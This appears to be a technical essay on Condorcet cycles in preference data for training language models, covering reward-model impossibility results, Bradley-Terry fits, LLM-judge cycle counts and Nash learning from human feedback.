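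Three dice form a cycle with probability 1/4, as they would if a separate coin toss decided the winner of each pair. *Intransitive Dice* conjectured that larger sets would also behave this way, in which case four dice would form a cycle with probability 3/8. Sah and Sawhney showed that larger sets do not.

Equal averages are a special assumption, but the score distributions of a language model's responses could plausibly have different shapes. Suppose y₁ is a plain answer that everyone scores 2. A detailed answer, y₂, gets 3 from 60% of people and 0 from the rest. A joking answer, y₃, gets 1 from 60% and 4 from the rest. Then 60% of people prefer y₂ to y₁, and 60% prefer y₁ to y₃. The 40% who give y₃ a 4 prefer it to y₂. If people's scores for y₂ and y₃ are independent, another 24% give y₃ a 1 and y₂ a 0, so 64% in total prefer y₃ to y₂, which completes a cycle.

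### How strong can the majorities in a cycle be?

The three majorities in a cycle of three responses average at most two-thirds. Each person can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the three majorities, as shares, add up to at most 2. This limit applies to any population or panel whose members rank the responses, whatever model produces the rankings.

A population divided equally among the three rotations reaches the limit, with a majority of exactly two-thirds on every pair. This is the three-response case of the distribution that Sauermann used to show that winners can be rarer than under impartial culture. Sauermann also found that, for a fixed list of three or more responses, the chance of a winner under this distribution falls exponentially as labelers are added. With three responses, the chance is 78% for three labelers and about 12% for 25, whereas under impartial culture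 it levels off at about 91%. This is consistent with the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues because the theorem excludes populations that already have a cycle.

Because of the two-thirds limit, counting a preference only if more than two-thirds of the panel share it prevents cycles of three. Longer cycles can have stronger majorities. Each person can agree with all but one of the preferences in a cycle of N responses, so the average majority can be as high as 1 − 1/N. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, points out that the N rotations of a single ranking reach this figure, so no fixed supermajority short of unanimity prevents cycles of every length. With m labelers and at least m responses, there can be a cycle in which only one person disagrees with each step. Requiring unanimity would rule out this cycle, but it would also leave many pairs with no preference.

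## Do real judgements of LLM outputs contain cycles?

Researchers have found cycles in judgements of language-model outputs, but mostly when a single language model was the judge. The theorem is about the majority preferences of a panel that ranks many responses to one prompt, and nobody seems to have published a count of cycles in such preferences.

Four kinds of cycle are easy to confuse:

- A panel's majorities can form a cycle even though every member has a consistent ranking. The theorem covers only this kind.
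- One person who compares responses two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- A language model acting as a judge can make the same inconsistent choices.
- Whole language models can form a cycle on a leaderboard if, over many prompts and voters, model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

We can learn little about one kind of cycle from evidence about another. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) gives the example of a method that draws a random ranking and uses it to answer every comparison. Its answers never form a cycle within one run, but they change from one run to the next. Each labeler in impartial culture behaves this way, and the majorities of a panel of such labelers often contain cycles. So checking each labeler for consistency cannot rule out cycles in the majorities.

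### Panels of people

Researchers can observe a panel's majority relation only if several people judge every pair of responses to the same prompt. Public datasets rarely allow this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one annotator per prompt for two well-known datasets, HH and PRISM. It also introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

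Even for those prompts, the data don't show the majority preference between each pair of responses, because each person only chose a favourite from four responses and didn't rank the other three. If ten people split 4, 3, 2 and 1, which of the top two the majority prefers depends on the three people who chose neither.

Larger datasets are no better for this purpose. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions, about four per question. By far the largest of its three sources takes comments from sites such as Reddit and treats a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later one has a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle because they come from scores.

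Some experiments use artificial cycles instead. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) starts from ratings of four responses and compares each pair on a different quality. For example, A might beat B on helpfulness, B beat C on honesty, and C beat A on truthfulness. Such data can show whether a model is able to learn a cycle, but not whether people's preferences contain one.

The closest evidence from people may still be Jamison's small panels of students, although they ranked things such as soups and cities.

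### One person

People often contradict their own earlier judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

These figures do not include a count of cycles, but they allow a rough estimate of how many cycles such noise would cause. Suppose each answer matches a person's fixed preference with probability p. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. If the person's fixed preferences rank three responses from best to worst, the chance that the three answers form a cycle is

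0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The first term is the probability that only the comparison between the best and worst responses is wrong, and the second is the probability that only that comparison is right. So even if one person's choices formed cycles in 16% of triples, ordinary inconsistency could explain all of them. The estimate assumes the same error rate on every pair, although people probably make more errors on close pairs.

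This noise also adds cycles to a panel's majorities when labelers judge each pair separately. Under impartial culture, a large panel's majorities form a cycle on three given responses 8.8% of the time. If each vote has a 20% chance of contradicting the labeler's ranking, the correlation between a labeler's votes on two pairs shrinks from −1/3 to −0.12, and the chance of a cycle rises to about 19%. A test that uses separate comparisons could therefore find far more cycles than would occur under the theorem's model of complete rankings.

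### Language models as judges

Cycles are easier to count when the judge is a language model, because extra comparisons are cheap. A judge that picks at random for each pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples. So does a judge that always picks the response shown first, if the order is random for every pair.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to the prompts in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The answers came from four sets of three language models, and each judge's preferences were averaged over both orders of presentation. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models judge every pair among eight summaries of each of 30 documents.

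*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a complete round robin of 80 texts, judged by a model called JEV. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts cycles only among pairs where the judge chose the same summary in both orders.

| Study | Judge | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21% to 23% |
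| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Four models | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% (639 of 82,160) |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | Several models | at most 1.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance as a judge. The order of presentation affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo formed cycles most often when all three models were closely matched. Some of its cycles occurred on prompts where the order made no difference, so a preference for one position cannot explain all of them.

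The 1.7% figure probably understates how often cycles occur, because it excludes pairs where the order changed the verdict, which tend to be close. In the JEV data, the order changed the winner in 36.6% of the pairs where JEV was least confident and in none where its confidence was above 95%. The counts are also small, so finding no cycles among 117 triples in one setting is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

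Gupta and Kumar stress that many documents can contain a cycle even when the average rate is low. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, only 0.8% of triples formed a cycle, but a third of the documents had at least one. This is close to what we would expect if cycles were independent, since each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, and a 0.8% chance for each triple would give 36% of documents a cycle. With Mistral Small, 4.1% of triples formed a cycle. The same calculation predicts that 90% of documents would have one, but only half did, because the cycles were concentrated in a few documents, including one where 30% of the triples were cyclic.

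The number of transitivity violations a study finds also depends on how it treats ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that another 2026 study attributed 85% to 90% of transitivity violations to ties. A judge who calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C violates transitivity without creating a Condorcet cycle.

Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open models which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. As the number of cases n grew, the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same, whereas in their Bradley-Terry simulation it fell roughly in proportion to 1/n². They present this as a marked difference between real judges and the Bradley-Terry model.

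However, the difference comes from how the lists were lengthened. In the simulation, each new item lies a fixed distance below the last, so most triples in a long list are easy to order. For the real cases, shorter lists were drawn at random from the full one. A random triple from one of these is also a random triple from the full list, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every length, even for a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model.

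Pooled answers from one language model can also resemble the answers of a panel. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in pooled answers as a mixture of several consistent orderings. Such a cycle has the same structure as one in a population with mixed tastes, and more samples from the model would not remove it.

### Whole models on a leaderboard

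Cycles on individual prompts can disappear when preferences are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pairing of 20 language models. Its choices on single prompts included cycles, but its average preferences had none among the 1,140 sets of three models. A few cycles appeared when they showed the judge each pair of responses in only one random order.

Human votes come mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines a selection of models in which GPT-4 beats every other model, but the votes do not give a single ranking of all the models. Sampling noise could cause this when models are closely matched.

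Most statistical tests of these votes check whether any set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them, and votes can fail such a test without containing a majority cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 60% of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two percentages imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three.

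Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested for this kind of misfit with 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The test divides the log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a remaining cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced a share as large as the real one. Xing warns that pooling votes across prompts and people can itself create a cyclic pattern.

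Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. People choose the stronger of two related models more often than the models' scores imply. For instance, Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models imply 60.3%.

Bakshi and colleagues describe this by multiplying the gap between two LLMs' scores by a positive factor that depends on how closely related the LLMs are. A positive factor changes the size of a majority but not its direction, so this misfit cannot produce a cycle. They also fitted statistical models that allow cycles. These reduced prediction error on held-out votes by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse than plain scores on pairs of LLMs that were not in the training data. If there are majority cycles in the Arena votes,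 they have little effect on predictions.

Cycles among whole models are common when the "voters" are measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tested every set of three out of six such measurements and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known knowledge test. This resembles the theorem's setting, with only three voters and many models, but the measurements are not random draws from a shared distribution, and testing 20 sets of voters in each subject gave more chances to find a cycle.

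### Elections

Ranked-choice elections provide much fuller data on majorities, and they rarely have cycles at the top. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. These elections could still have cycles among the losing candidates.

On average, there were between five and seven candidates and at least 5,000 voters. With so few candidates and so many voters, these results do not conflict with the theorem.

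Small online polls are closer to the theorem's setting. Of the 22,309 that Todd and Volić examined, only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner had nine options and 33 ballots on average. By comparison, under impartial culture a panel of 25 has a winner among ten options 52.5% of the time. Ties probably explain why some of the real polls had no winner.

How often one candidate beats every other outright also depends on the kind of ranking. This happens in 86% of elections in the varied collection used in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), but in only 37% of those based on rankings of cities.

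The cycles that do occur can depend on very few votes. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, there would have been no cycle.

In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (2001), Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented a cycle in a poll of Danish voters on their preferred prime minister. Since a poll only samples the electorate, such a cycle could in principle result from sampling error alone.

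### How many labels would a full test need?

Suppose 25 labelers each compare all 190 pairs among 20 responses to one prompt. The test needs 4,750 labels, and at a minute per comparison, each labeler would work for more than three hours. Fifty prompts would require 237,500 labels, slightly more than the 233,319 comparisons in all of Community Alignment.

Sorting would reduce the total to at most 1,725 labels per prompt, because a labeler can order 20 responses with at most 69 comparisons by merging short sorted lists into longer ones. But this method infers the remaining answers by assuming that the labeler is consistent. With all 190 comparisons, researchers could count each labeler's own cycles and check how much they contribute to the panel's.

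A cycle in such a test would not be surprising, because twenty responses contain 1,140 triples. If the responses were evenly matched and each labeler had a consistent ranking, about 8.4% of the triples, or 96, would be cyclic. If the rewards were spread at random over a range in which the largest possible weight is ten times the smallest, there would be between 10 and 20 cyclic triples, according to the normal approximation. A more useful test would fit a Luce model to the labels and check whether the panel has more cyclic triples than the model predicts.

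### Would fresh labelers produce the same cycle?

A cycle in one panel may come from the particular people on it, or it may exist in the whole population. To find out which, researchers can ask new people, recruited in the same way, about the same three pairs. They should fix the three responses and the direction of the cycle in advance, because a new search through 1,140 triples would probably find other cycles by chance. Asking the original labelers again would only measure how consistent those people are.

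If the three responses tie in the population, a new panel of 25 people with consistent rankings repeats the cycle in the same direction about 4% of the time. If the population is divided equally among the three rotations, which gives the strongest possible three-way cycle, a new panel repeats it about 88% of the time.

Weaker population cycles are much harder to confirm. In the earlier example of three groups with different tastes, each majority in the cycle was 53.3%. A panel of 25 new labelers would repeat that cycle only about 15% of the time, so a failure to repeat it would be little evidence against it. A panel of about 1,000 would repeat it at least 95% of the time.

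Even then, one of the majorities might be so narrow that it could easily have come from an evenly divided population. Researchers would need about 3,200 new labelers to have a 95% chance of ruling out an even split on all three pairs at the usual 5% significance level. If all three majorities passed that test, the labelers could not be drawing their rankings from a Luce model with shared weights, because population preferences in that model never form a cycle.

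## Do the cycles show that a reward model cannot represent human preferences?

A reward model gives each response one number, so it cannot agree with every majority in a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a panel's majorities contain no cycle, some reward function agrees with all of them. Since cycles are almost certain in long lists of responses, they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Their theorem is correct, but the conclusion holds only for the preferences of a particular panel. In the Luce model, a reward function describes the population's preferences exactly.

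### When a reward function exists

Liu and colleagues say that a reward function r captures the majority preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of the labelers prefer y to y′. According to their Theorem 2.1, when no pair ties, such a function exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

A cycle rules out such a function, because the scores would have to fall at every step and still return to their starting value. If there is no cycle, at least one response loses to no other, since a list in which every response loses to another must contain a cycle, as shown earlier. We can then construct the function by giving an unbeaten response the highest score, removing it, and repeating with the rest, each time assigning a lower score. If y beats y′, then y′ cannot be removed while y is still on the list, so y gets the higher score.

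This argument also works with ties, so the theorem does not need its assumption that no pair ties. Liu and colleagues use the assumption because they prove the theorem differently. They insert the responses one at a time into a chain in which each beats the next, then show that without a cycle each response also beats every response further down the chain.

When there are no ties, we only need to check sets of three responses for cycles. The earlier argument for cycles of four extends to any length. Comparing y₁ with y₃ either gives a cycle of three or lets us drop y₂, and we can repeat this until only three responses are left.

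A quicker check is to count how many of the other responses each response beats. Without ties, there is no cycle exactly when these counts are all different, and the counts can then serve as the rewards. For example, three responses in order have counts of 2, 1 and 0, while three responses in a cycle each have a count of 1.

### Only the order matters, but every pair counts

The definition only requires the scores to put responses in the right order. The majority can be 51% or 99%, and the gap between two rewards can be 0.1 or 10. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the reward gaps to reproduce the percentages, so if no function can get the order right, no Bradley-Terry reward can match the percentages. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their impossibility result as particularly strong.

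The definition is also strict in requiring the reward to agree with the majority on every pair. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and a single wrong pair counts as a failure. A cycle guarantees at least one error but does not determine how many there are.

For three labelers under impartial culture, 1/18 of the triples are cyclic on average. Any reward function disagrees with the majority on at least one pair in each cyclic triple, and each pair belongs to n − 2 triples, so it must get at least 1/54 of the pairs wrong on average, or about 1.9%. Scoring the responses in a long list by their average rank gets about 15.8% wrong. The best reward function therefore agrees with between 84% and 98% of the panel's majorities.

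Liu and colleagues distinguish their theorem from economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences, and the group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two, then one person dictates the result. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

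Arrow's theorem covers many rules, but it shows only that each fails for some possible set of rankings. A rule could still work for most panels. Theorem 2.1 covers only majority rule, but it identifies exactly which panels cause a failure, so Liu and colleagues can then ask how often failures occur.

### From cycles to a limit on training

If the list of responses is long enough, a fixed panel's majority preferences almost certainly contain a cycle, so by Theorem 2.1 almost certainly no reward function agrees with all of the panel's majorities. Liu and colleagues infer that language models trained with human feedback "will fail to effectively represent human preferences".

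They add that labelers usually rank only a few responses and that developers usually stop training before the language model settles on the response with the highest reward.

Short lists make cycles less likely. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that each InstructGPT labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt, the data for that prompt contain no cycle. Even with a panel of three under impartial culture, there is no cycle among four responses 83% of the time.

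Stopping training early limits how far the language model follows the rewards, and so how much harm a wrong reward can do, but it does not help a reward function fit a cycle.

### The population has a reward function

The inference has a more basic problem. Under the Luce model, the reward log λ predicts the exact percentage of the population that prefers each response in every pair, however long the list is and however many cycles a panel forms. Under impartial culture, equal rewards for all responses correctly predict an even split on every pair.

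Under the Luce model, a reward function represents the population perfectly, even though cycles are nearly certain in a panel. The theorem limits how closely a reward function can match the majority preferences of a single panel.

Copying the cycles may not be desirable. Suppose y₁ has weight 3 and y₂ has weight 2, so that 60% of the population prefers y₁. The reward log λ ranks y₁ first and so correctly predicts a new labeler's choice 60% of the time. The majority of a three-person panel prefers y₁ only 64.8% of the time, so following it gives a correct prediction in 0.648 × 0.6 + 0.352 × 0.4, or about 53%, of cases. A model flexible enough to reproduce the panel's cycles would also copy its majority when that majority prefers y₂.

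### When the panel matters, or the population is mixed

One reply is that the panel may be the group whose preferences matter. For example, if three doctors want a language model to write advice for their own clinic, a cycle in their rankings is a cycle in the preferences that matter.

Whether the cycle lasts depends on what the randomness in the Luce model represents. If each doctor has a fixed ranking, and chance only determined which doctors work at the clinic, the cycle will still be there next week. If each doctor's answers vary from day to day, it may not be. People's answers did vary in the small experiment described earlier, where they repeated their original choice only 68% of the time.

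Unlike the doctors, most labelers stand in for a much larger group of users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward fitted to the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not serve society's preferences. This serious problem comes from the choice of labelers and can arise with or without cycles.

A better reply is that the population itself may have a cycle. If it mixes groups with different tastes, its majority preferences can form a cycle that adding labelers will not remove, and no reward function can then represent those preferences. This would support the conclusion of Liu and colleagues, but their theorem on the Luce model could not establish it, because the theorem assumes that every labeler has the same weights.

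The argument would instead need evidence of how common such populations are. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly choosing the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, with every combination of shares equally likely. About 6% of these populations had a cycle. Real populations are not random in this way, and nobody seems to have measured how often they have cycles over language-model responses.

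### How much does a cycle cost?

Liu and colleagues leave open how far the best reward function falls short, but suggest that this may depend on the number and structure of the cycles.

Cycles among nearly equal responses do little harm to the population. If two weights are within 10% of each other, a developer who puts the lighter response first still agrees with at least 47.6% of the population. In large panels, nearly all cycles are among such closely matched responses. By the earlier normal approximation, a panel of 400 cannot reliably order responses whose weights are within about 10% of each other, but it can usually order pairs that are much further apart.

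With a small panel, however, the responses in a cycle often have quite different weights. Suppose the rewards are spread at random over a range in which the largest possible weight is ten times the smallest. Averaging the exact formula for three labelers over this range gives a 3.1% chance that a random triple forms a cycle. Fewer than 1% of the cyclic triples have all three weights within 10% of each other. In about 35%, the largest weight is less than twice the smallest, and in about 34% it is more than three times the smallest.

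When one response has three times the weight of another, 75% of the population prefers it. A developer who sees a cycle in three people's rankings therefore cannot assume that the responses are about equally good or that their order doesn't matter.

If the population itself has a cycle, even the best reward function must lose some accuracy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove a lower bound on this loss. They measure it by cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. For three responses, let C be the sum of the log-odds around the circle:

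C = log[p₁₂/(1 − p₁₂)] + log[p₂₃/(1 − p₂₃)] + log[p₃₁/(1 − p₃₁)],

where pᵢⱼ is the share of the population that prefers yᵢ to yⱼ. Bradley-Terry probabilities always give C = 0, because the reward differences cancel. Under a mild limit on the size of the reward gaps, the loss is at least the average over random triples of κC²/18, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs.

The extra loss is small when the majorities are narrow. If all three majorities equal 1/2 + δ, the best reward function gives all three responses the same score, and for small δ the extra loss per comparison is about 2δ². For the strongest possible cycle of three, with majorities of two-thirds, the extra loss is 0.057. For the earlier mixture of three groups, with majorities of 53.3%, it is 0.0022, about 25 times smaller. The loss from predicting a fair coin flip is 0.693.

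The theorem of Liu and his co-authors is about a growing number of responses, though Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

A reward model can also miss a cycle because it does not distinguish between the responses in the cycle. Dong and colleagues divide the total loss into a part from responses that the model does not distinguish and a part from preferences that no scores can fit. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second. In their experiments, which included people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

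If the detailed representation keeps every distinction in the simpler one, a reward model can always assign the same scores it would with the simpler one, so adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable total. The increase in the total must therefore have a cause other than cycles alone, such as the way the rewards were fitted.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with other data

Even without a cycle, a developer may not find the reward function that Theorem 2.1 guarantees. Developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry reward, whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

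Suppose labelers compare every pair equally often and the developer can give each response any score. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation for each response:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ), summing over all the other responses.

The fit therefore matches each response's average win rate, though it may get individual pairs wrong. A higher reward always means a higher average win rate, so the rewards order the responses by average rank. Voting theorists call this order the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that Bradley-Terry rewards follow this order.

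Liu and colleagues give an example with five labelers:

| Number of labelers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ |
| 3 | y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ |

Here y₃ beats both other responses by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But y₁ has the best average rank, at 1.6, compared with 1.8 for y₃ and 2.6 for y₂. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 0.30 for y₁, 0 for y₃ and −1.24 for y₂. The fitted percentages are quite far from the actual ones:

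| Preference | Labelers who hold it | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 100% | 82% |
| y₃ over y₁ | 60% | 42% |
| y₃ over y₂ | 60% | 78% |

These majorities contain no cycle. Scores of 3 for y₃, 2 for y₁ and 1 for y₂ would agree with all of them, so the error comes from the fitting method, not from giving each response a single number.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same rankings, with colours in place of responses, and finds the result counterintuitive. Still, y₁ has some merit as a compromise, since no labeler ranks it last and two of the five rank y₃ last.

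The effect of y₂ is harder to defend. Every labeler ranks it directly below y₁, as they might rank a slightly worse copy of the same answer. Without y₂, the fit puts y₃ first, because three of the five labelers prefer y₃ to y₁. Adding y₂ moves y₁ to the top. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options as a known weakness of the Borda count. Near-copies among a language model's responses could therefore affect which response the fit puts first.

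Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting labels avoids the problem. If only one labeler judges each pair, a response's average win rate depends only on how many comparisons it wins, so a response that wins all of them gets the highest reward. They offer this to explain why training with human feedback works well in practice.

However, their guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may not match the panel's majorities. Suppose we give each pair in the five-labeler example to a separately chosen random member of the panel. Then y₃, the panel's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons and comes first in the fit only 36% of the time, while y₁ does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle and the fit gives all the responses equal rewards.

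Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several votes on each pair and recording only which response the majority prefers. The fit then ranks responses by their number of majority wins, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, y₃ has two wins, y₁ has one and y₂ has none, so the order is now right. If there are no ties and some reward agrees with every majority, this method finds such a reward.

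However, it needs many more labels and ignores the size of each majority. Those sizes are useful if labelers share one set of Luce weights, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses them to estimate log λ.

### Problems that need no cycle

A Bradley-Terry reward also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that these predictions can be unreliable when other preferences are nearly unanimous.

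Suppose a reward model has learned that people prefer A to B 98.01% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives a 50% preference for A over C. If the first figure is 99.99% instead, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper gives about 96%, which doesn't match its own formula). A change of two percentage points on one pair changes the prediction for another by almost fifty.

The size of this effect follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If p is the preference for A over B and q is the predicted preference for A over C, a small change in p changes q by q(1 − q)/(p(1 − p)) times as much. At p = 0.99, this multiplier can be as high as 25. For moderate preferences, where no weight is more than ten times another, the multiplier is at most about 3.

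Xu and Kankanhalli found similar swings when they trained Llama 3 8B on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. When they fixed one preference at 99% and varied another, the model's preference on the pair missing from the data moved from near 0 to near 1. Some swings occurred where their theory did not predict them. Their analysis assumes preferences are transitive, so it does not apply to cycles.

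Even a reward that agrees with every majority can serve people badly, because a majority vote does not measure how much each person cares. This can happen with only two responses, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.5 from y₁ and 0 from y₂, while the other 40% get 0 from y₁ and 1 from y₂. The average utility is 0.3 for y₁ and 0.4 for y₂. If a user prefers one response to another with probability σ(5 × the difference in utility), then 55.7% of choices favour y₁. The fitted reward ranks y₁ first, as the majority does, although y₂ is better for users on average.

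Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this loss can become. They let each user have their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and replace the 5 in the example with a number β, which sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The fitted reward describes what they call a "mythical user". Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model delivers. In the example, the ratio is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

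If training can change the language model without limit, the distortion of a Bradley-Terry reward is at least about β when β is large. Alipour and Goyal proved that the Borda count, which gives the same order, has a distortion of at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many responses there are. For β = 5, this is 5.07. Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee less than half this figure, or 2.53, if each user makes only one comparison.

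Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, and this can make the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reward-based training can then grow exponentially with β. The distortion can have no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the method of choosing pairs makes some responses more likely to appear together.

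## What does training on pairwise preferences do when there are cycles?

A developer can avoid the limits of a reward model by training a *preference model* instead, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) do in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. A preference model takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because it gives a number to each pair of responses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' theorem to explain why reward-based methods fall short.

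Without rewards, however, there is no highest score to train towards. In a cycle every response loses to another, so the developer needs a different definition of the best language model. Munos and his co-authors take their definition from game theory.

### A game between two language models

In a two-player game, each player chooses a language model. Both models respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their model's response. The two payoffs add up to 1 and the rules treat the players alike, so neither player can guarantee more than one half. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player can raise their own payoff by changing only their own choice. This game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose the same language model, and *Nash learning from human feedback* aims to find that model.

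For a single prompt, a language model is a list of probabilities, one for each response. We call this list a *mix*. A mix is an equilibrium if there is no single response that people prefer to it more than half the time. Checking single responses is enough, because another mix can do no better than the best response it contains.

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed this solution in 1965 as a way to choose a winner by lottery, and voting theorists now call it a *maximal lottery*. The margin of one candidate over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery has an average margin of at least zero against every other lottery. With m labelers, the margin is 2m times the amount by which the Nash payoff exceeds one half, so both definitions give the same mix. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves this equivalence,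 including when some people are indifferent, as long as they then choose at random. With an odd number of labelers who all have strict rankings, there is exactly one such mix.

### The equilibrium of a three-response cycle

Suppose 51% of the labelers prefer y₁ to y₂, 60% prefer y₂ to y₃, and 70% prefer y₃ to y₁. Let the mix give the three responses probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Against this mix, each response earns one half plus the following amount:

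- y₁ earns 0.01p₂ − 0.20p₃
- y₂ earns 0.10p₃ − 0.01p₁
- y₃ earns 0.20p₁ − 0.10p₂

At equilibrium none of these amounts can be positive. Their average, weighted by p₁, p₂ and p₃, is always zero, because a mix ties with itself. So the amount for every response with a positive probability must be zero.

All three responses must have positive probabilities. A single response loses to another, and in a mix of only two, the one that beats the other would earn more than zero. Setting the three amounts to zero gives

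p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = 0.10 : 0.20 : 0.01.

Dividing by the total of 0.31 gives shares of 32% for y₁, 65% for y₂ and 3% for y₃. In any cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two.

y₃ gets so little of the mix, even though it has the largest victory, because y₁ gains only one point against y₂ and loses twenty against y₃. For y₁ to break even, the mix must contain twenty times as much y₂ as y₃.

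A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same preferences, with every pair compared equally often, would rank y₃ first. Its average win rate is 55%, compared with 54.5% for y₂ and 40.5% for y₁. Unconstrained training on this reward would lead the model to always produce y₃, although 60% of the labelers prefer y₂ to y₃.

No alternative is preferred to the mix more than half of the time. Always answering y₂ would be nearly as safe here, since it loses to only one other response, by 51% to 49%. Mixing helps much more in a cycle with three majorities of two-thirds, because any single response then loses to another by two to one.

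The shares can also jump when a majority changes sides. If support for y₁ over y₂ falls from 51% to 49%, y₂ beats both other responses and its share rises from 65% to 100%.

### When one response gets all the probability

By Theorem 3.1 of Liu and colleagues, when no two responses tie, the game has an equilibrium with a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. If this equilibrium exists, it is the only one.

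If always giving y\* is an equilibrium, no other response beats y\*. Since there are no ties, y\* must beat every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Conversely, nothing beats a Condorcet winner, so always giving it is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium, because the winner beats any mix that puts some probability on other responses.

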